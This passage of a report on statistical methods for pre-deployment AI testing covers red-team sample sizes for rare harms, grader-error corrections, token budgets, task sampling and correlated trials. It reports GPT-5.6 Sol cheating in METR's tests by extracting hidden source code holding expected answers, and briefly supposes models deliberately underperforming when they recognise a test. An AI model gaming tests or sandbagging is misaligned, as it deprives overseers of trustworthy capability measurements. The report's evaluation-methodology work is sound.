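*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) uses sequential testing for a different question, the chance that the next input will produce a kind of failure the testers have not yet seen. Testers also need a rule for deciding whether two failures are the same kind.

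Some Bayesians argue that none of these corrections is necessary. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) cites the stopping rule principle, under which a Bayesian conclusion depends only on the prior and the data, not on why testing stopped. Its method still requires test questions from a well-defined population and a model that behaves consistently throughout the test.

The principle is correct about Bayesian probabilities, but those probabilities don't limit how often a particular model is falsely cleared. Suppose an evaluator starts with a uniform prior and stops as soon as the probability that the rate is below 20% reaches 95%. A model with a true rate of exactly 20% would pass within 29 trials about 10% of the time. An evaluator who stops this way should also report the false clearance rate for a model at the trigger.

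### Kaur's limit for rare outcomes

If an outcome is very rare, we may learn little from even a huge number of trials in which it never occurs. Kaur studies how much a red-team evaluation with no harmful output should change anyone's mind. In these evaluations, testers send a model prompts meant to make it produce harmful output.

Kaur's argument compares two hypotheses about the harm rate. One is an elevated rate p, and the other is an acceptable rate r × p, where r is a fraction such as one half. If n independent prompts produce no harm, the likelihood ratio of the elevated rate to the acceptable one is

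[(1 − p) / (1 − r·p)]^n ≈ e^(−n·p·(1 − r))

This is the reciprocal of Wald's ratio. Multiplying the odds that the model has the elevated rate by this number gives the odds after the test. When p is very small, the number is close to 1, so the odds hardly change. Fourteen clean trials cut the odds of a 20% rate against a 10% rate by a factor of five, but 520 clean prompts cut the odds of a 0.1% rate against a 0.05% rate by only 23%.

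To reduce the odds to a fraction τ of what they were, the evaluator needs about −ln τ / (p(1 − r)) clean trials. Kaur takes 100,000 trials as the most that anyone could afford, with r and τ both one half. The smallest elevated rate for which such a test can halve the odds is then

0.693 / (100,000 × 0.5) = 1.4 × 10⁻⁵

or about one in 72,000. A model that produced harm once in 100,000 prompts would pass all 100,000 without any harm 37% of the time. The table gives the number of clean trials for three standards of evidence, again with r at one half:

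| Elevated harm rate | To halve the odds | To hold false clearance below 5% | To cut the odds tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 138 | 299 | 458 |
| 0.1% | 1,386 | 2,995 | 4,602 |
| 0.01% | 13,862 | 29,956 | 46,049 |
| 0.001% | 138,629 | 299,572 | 460,514 |

The eight public test suites that Kaur reviewed have between 250 and 2,100 prompts each. Seven of them are large enough to keep false clearance below 5% at a harm rate of 1%, but none is large enough at 0.1%. Kaur therefore disagrees with critics who consider such suites almost worthless.

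Kaur also calculates that, at a harm rate of 1% and 520 prompts, a clean result carries 1.4 times as much evidence as a single harmful output. This is less striking than it sounds, because five harmful outputs would be normal at that rate, so a single one favours the safer hypothesis too.

The mathematics is a version of the rule of three, as Kaur acknowledges, so the exact limit depends on the chosen standards. If the alternative is a model that never produces harm, the smallest rate at which the odds halve falls to one in 144,000. Allowing only a 5% chance of false clearance instead raises the limit to about one in 33,000. These choices move the limit by a factor of two in either direction, but 100,000 trials still cannot establish much about a one-in-a-million event. Kaur does not say that any particular danger is that rare, and notes that the real rates for chemical, biological and nuclear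 misuse are largely unmeasured.

The evidence required depends on how harmful a mistake would be. If releasing an unsafe model is a hundred times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and the two hypotheses start out equally likely, the developer should release the model only once the odds that it is unsafe have fallen a hundredfold. This takes 915 clean trials if the elevated rate is 1%, and 92,097 if it is 0.01%.

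The limit also assumes approximately independent trials and a fixed rule for what counts as harm. A stricter grader that also flags borderline outputs would record a higher harm rate, which could make the category testable with a feasible number of trials. Better elicitation can do the same. Kaur imagines a red-team campaign that succeeds 90% of the time against an unsafe model and 10% of the time against an acceptable one. A single failed campaign would cut the odds that the model is unsafe by a factor of nine, about as much as 4,400 clean prompts at a harm rate of 0.1%. These numbers are illustrative, and an evaluator could justify them only by running the campaign on a model known to have the capability. The campaign counts as one trial, even if the attacker tries a hundred prompts and adjusts each one to the last answer.

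Software engineers have the same problem with programs that almost never fail. According to *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026), showing by sampling alone that a program fails at most once in a billion runs takes about three billion runs without a failure. Confidence sequences increase that number only by a small factor. If engineers can prove that the program is correct on all but a thousandth of its inputs, they need only three million runs, all sampled from that remainder. Evaluators have no comparable proof for a large language model's behaviour, so for very rare harms they need either a much more discriminating test or another kind of evidence.

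## Assumptions behind the stated confidence

The 19.9% upper bound from 5 successes in 50 trials describes the ten invented tasks, run with one set-up. Its 95% confidence holds only if the grader scored every trial correctly and the trials on each task were independent. Applying the bound to a better set-up or to other tasks requires further assumptions. All these assumptions can fail in several ways that make the bound too low, and running more trials of the same kind rarely helps.

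### Scoring errors

Suppose the grader accepts a share s of true successes and wrongly accepts a share f of true failures. Then

recorded rate = s × true rate + f × (1 − true rate)

and solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (recorded rate − f) / (s − f)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models that grade other models' answers. If s is larger than f, a higher recorded rate always means a higher true rate, so the formula also converts an upper bound on the recorded rate into an upper bound on the true rate.

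If the grader misses one true success in five and never accepts a failure, the bound on the invented data rises from 19.9% to 19.9% / 0.8, or about 25%. If it also accepts 2% of failures, the corrected bound is 22.9%. An evaluator who hasn't measured f, the share of failures the grader accepts, can safely set it to zero, because that gives a higher bound whenever the uncorrected bound is below s, the share of true successes it accepts.

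Lee and colleagues show that a grader that sometimes passes failed attempts and sometimes fails successful ones overstates low success rates and understates high ones. This grader overstates true success rates below 9.1% and understates those above it, so a model whose true rate is exactly at the 20% trigger would have an average recorded rate of 17.6%.

Graders of agent tasks do make such errors. Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, re-examined 150 recorded failures from five benchmarks in which a model operates websites or a desktop. The model had actually done the task in 10.7% of them. Another 4.7% came from broken tasks, such as one that asked for the battery level of a virtual machine without a battery. WebArena's grader had wrongly failed 5 of 23 runs, while WorkArena's had wrongly failed none of 24.

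The 10.7% is a share of recorded failures, not the share of true successes that the grader missed. If it applied to the 45 failures in the invented data, the grader would have missed about five successes and recorded five, so s would be only about one half. The share of recorded failures that are missed successes is probably lower on tasks that a model rarely solves, since there are fewer successes to miss.

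Test builders can easily overlook faults in their graders. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) describes 28 grader defects in a suite of software tasks, of which 24 rejected correct work and 2 accepted incorrect work. The builders had first blamed the model in all but one case. *FrontierPhysics* (2026) warns that some task writers try to keep pass rates low by making graders so strict that even an expert's correct solution may fail.

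The evaluator also has to estimate s, the share of correct solutions that the grader accepts. Suppose experts collect 50 solutions that they know are correct, and the grader accepts 40. The estimate of s is 80%, but the true value could be lower. To keep 95% confidence overall, the evaluator can allow a 2.5% chance of error in each of two limits. The upper limit on the measured success rate is then 21.8%, and the lower limit on s is 66.3%. Dividing the first by the second gives an upper bound of 33% on the true success rate.

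Correct solutions are scarce for tasks that models almost never solve, so experts may have to write them. The grader may then treat the model's solutions differently from the experts'. As *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) points out, a larger calibration sample narrows the interval but can't remove the assumption that the sample resembles the cases it is used to correct.

The correction can also produce impossible rates when there are few labels. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) applied it to a film catalogue with three labelled examples of one kind, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) accounts for both grader error and clustering by resampling whole papers and drawing new values for the grader's accuracy in each round. An evaluator could resample whole tasks in the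 same way, but would still get a bound of zero if every trial failed.

So far s has been the same on every task, but many defects affect only one task's grader. In an audit of the benchmark Agents' Last Exam, *Veritas* (2026) found that 27 of 82 task graders either accepted a wrong answer or rejected a correct one. If two of the ten graders in the invented suite rejected every correct answer, the model could have a 100% success rate on both tasks and the data would not show it. The bound on the fixed-suite rate would then rise from 25% to 40%.

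With only 50 trials, the best remedy is for experts to read all of them and correct the scores before anyone calculates a bound.

### Cheating in METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol

Sometimes an evaluator knows exactly what the model did and still has to decide whether it counts as a success. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, faced this decision in June when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task that the model completes half the time. It measures a task's length by how long a skilled person would need to complete it.

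GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic set-up. In one task it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The estimate depended heavily on how METR scored these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
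| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

The upper end of the first interval is about 3.5 times the estimate, but counting cheating as success multiplies the estimate by at least 24. The interval accounts for sampling error under one scoring rule but not for the choice of rule, which mattered far more here. METR did not consider any of the three figures robust.

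Much less cheating could change the result in the invented case. If one of the 45 failures had been a cheating attempt, the bound would be below the trigger only if that attempt were counted as a failure (19.9%), not if it were discarded (20.3%) or counted as a success (22.3%).

None of the three rules is right in general. Scoring a cheating attempt as a failure can understate the model's ability, because the model may also be able to solve the task honestly, but using a stolen answer key doesn't show that it can. The evaluator should fix the environment and rerun those trials. If that is impossible, a claim that the success rate is below the trigger should still hold when every cheating attempt is counted as a success.

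### Elicitation

An upper bound on a model's success rate applies only to the prompts, tools and token budget that the evaluator used. A better set-up can raise that rate, and the evaluator can't calculate by how much from the original trials.

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, measured the effect of larger budgets. They gave six models five runs per task under each of two feedback conditions, allowed repeated submissions, and recorded when each model first reached a correct answer:

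| Benchmark | Usual budget | Larger budget | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (research mathematics) | 1 million tokens | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 tokens | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million tokens | 30 million | 0.3 points |

The gains varied a lot between models, and the FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 tasks. In half the runs, the model also received feedback on whether each submission was correct, which a real user could provide only where answers are easy to check. Still, a 12-point gain would matter more than most differences between statistical methods in this report's examples.

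The effect can be larger on long hacking tasks. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, no model completed the range "The Last Ones" on a budget below 30 million tokens. Fifty trials capped at 20 million would presumably all have failed, giving an exact upper bound of 5.8% on the success rate. With a cap of 100 million, the newer version of Claude Mythos Preview completed the range in 6 of 10 attempts. The 5.8% bound would be valid at 20 million tokens but almost useless for estimating the success rate of an attacker with a larger budget.

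A larger token budget doesn't always raise a model's success rate. In the joint exercise described in *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, doubling one model's limit of 2.5 million tokens barely changed its success rate on Cybench, even though it had used up the original limit in about 81% of its failures. An evaluator therefore has to measure the effect of the budget, ideally by plotting success rate against it. If the curve is still rising at the cap, AISI treats the score as a lower bound on what the model can do.

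On a fixed budget, raising the token limit leaves less money for additional trials. Five trials capped at 10 million tokens can cost as much as one capped at 50 million. The five would give a tighter bound, but on a less relevant success rate. Long runs can still be affordable. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports an average cost of about $10 for a run at its 50-million-token limit. A long run also shows whether the model had succeeded by 10 million tokens, so the evaluator can usually recover the low-budget result from it.

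Weak elicitation weakens a claim that a model is capable much less than a claim that it is incapable. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the model solved a new AISI range in all 12 attempts. The 95% lower bound on its success rate is 78%, and an attacker could use AISI's set-up or a better one.

A model might also deliberately underperform when it recognises a test. Its results could then look exactly like a weaker model's, so evidence against this has to come from outside the test results.

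### Tasks that nobody drew at random

The bounds on the task-population rate assume that the suite is a random sample of the population, but evaluators choose tasks that they can build, score and afford to run. If they keep only tasks that earlier models failed, the suite may be harder than the population and the bound too low. If they leave out human defenders or give the model a simplified network to attack, the suite may be easier and the bound too high.

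Kaur explains that a test with no successes puts no statistical limit on the success rate in real use unless the evaluator assumes some link between the test and real use. Success might be concentrated in a kind of task that is very rare in the test and very common in real use.

One way to state that assumption is to estimate the share c of the real range that the suite represents. If U is the bound for that share, and the model might always succeed on the rest, then

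overall rate ≤ c × U + (1 − c)

With one trial on each of 50 tasks and no successes, the upper bound U is 5.8%. The overall bound is then below 20% only if the suite represents at least about 85% of the range. The share it represents is a judgement, but outside experts can dispute it. The overall bound assumes a 100% success rate on the missing tasks, which is often too pessimistic. An evaluator with good reason to think those tasks are harder could use a lower rate.

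Evaluators can do better by listing the kinds of task that matter before building any, then choosing among them at random. If that is too expensive, the developer can claim the bound only for the tasks in the suite and argue separately that the AI would be less likely to succeed on the real tasks.

Related tasks cause a further problem, even in a carefully chosen suite. Suppose the ten tasks run on five simulated networks, two on each, and the model fails every trial. To draw conclusions about other networks, the evaluator can safely count only five samples. The guaranteed bound then rises from 26% to 45%, and it holds only if the five networks were drawn at random. The choice of network adds no uncertainty to a much narrower claim about new tasks on those same five networks.

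A shared skill can have the same effect. If all ten tasks begin with an unfamiliar remote-desktop tool that the model can't operate, the evaluator has mostly tested that one obstacle ten times. The result is correct for the current model and tool, but a small change to the tool could raise the model's success rate on all ten tasks. Starting some trials after the shared step would show whether the model can do the rest.

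### Trials that affect each other

The bound on the fixed-suite success rate remains valid when outcomes are correlated only because some tasks are easier than others. But even this bound assumes that one trial's outcome doesn't affect another's, so dependence between runs of the same task can make it invalid.

A shared fault, such as an expired password or a crashed server, can ruin a whole batch of trials. If an evaluator clears any model with at most five successes in 50 trials, a model whose true success rate is exactly at the 20% trigger has a 4.8% chance of being falsely cleared. If there is also a 10% chance that a fault turns the entire batch into recorded failures, the false clearance rate rises to 14.3%. If each trial instead has a separate 10% chance of such a fault, the rate rises to 9.3%.

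The separate faults have the same effect as a grader that misses one success in ten, so the same correction works and gives a bound of 22.1% on the invented data. No such correction exists for the batch fault, because the evaluator has seen only one batch. The evaluator can guard against it by running a known solution before and after each batch and by spreading the trials over several days and machines. The evaluator should also repeat trials that crashed, following a rule that is set in advance and doesn't depend on whether the model was doing well.

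Cached state can push the bound in either direction. Files left over from one run may help the next run or break it, and memory can do the same. *CyberGym-E2E* (2026) gave models a second attempt at hacking tasks they had failed, with a fresh context and lessons from the first attempt. This feedback raised success rates by 5 to 7 percentage points. If useful notes leak between trials by accident, the evaluator overestimates the success rate of a fresh start, and the bound is conservative. If the notes wrongly say that the task is impossible, later trials may all fail for the same reason.

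Real attackers can deliberately keep notes between attempts, so the usual pass@k formula underestimates their chance of success. To measure that chance, the evaluator would have to run whole campaigns, each starting without memory, and treat each campaign as one trial. Kaur counts a second campaign as another trial only if it uses a different operator or random seed and shares no state with the first.

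### Several suites

A developer may test hacking, biology and other abilities in separate suites, each with its own trigger. Whether the 5% error limit needs a correction depends on what the developer wants to claim.

If a developer clears a model only when the upper bound is below the trigger on all four suites, no correction for testing several suites is needed. A model that is really at or above the trigger on the biology suite, for example, has at most a 5% chance of passing that suite. Requiring it to pass the other three as well cannot make false clearance more likely, even if the suites' results are related.

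Requiring a model to pass every suite causes more false alarms. A safe model with an 80% chance of passing each of four independent suites has only a 41% chance of passing all four. The evaluator may need more tasks in each suite to raise that chance.

The developer needs a correction if it publishes four upper bounds and says with 95% confidence that all of them hold. Each bound has up to a 5% chance of being too low, so the chance that at least one is too low can reach 20% (18.5% if the suites are independent). As with the bounds on ten separate tasks, the evaluator divides the 5% error allowance equally among the bounds, which gives each of the four 1.25%. For 5 successes in 50 trials, this raises the bound from 19.9% to 23.6%.

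The same correction applies if the developer clears each ability separately and wants at most a 5% chance of any false clearance. It also applies if a good result on one suite is enough to clear the model, because a model at the trigger level on all four suites would get four chances to pass.

### Whether to report a bound at all

One objection to formal bounds is that "95% confidence" sounds as if it covers every source of error. Readers may pay more attention to the difference between 19.9% and 20% than to a grader or token budget that could move the result by ten points. Evaluators can reach a conclusion without relying on the interval. METR, for example, used other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities to judge that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks.

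Kaur accepts many criticisms of current safety tests but still wants developers to publish exact bounds, along with the type of trial, the elicitation method and the evidence that the test resembles real use. Calculating the bounds requires no extra data, because developers already have the counts. Leaving them out doesn't improve the grader, and it hides the one error that anybody can calculate.

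Kaur has the better argument, provided the developer also shows how few label changes would overturn the conclusion. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* does this for a comparison between two prompts, where changing seven of 600 labels would remove the estimated difference. In the invented data, rescoring one failure as a success would overturn the conclusion, so the claim depends on a nearly perfect grader. If all 50 trials had failed, the bound on the fixed-suite rate would stay below 20% unless at least six of those failures turned out to be successes.
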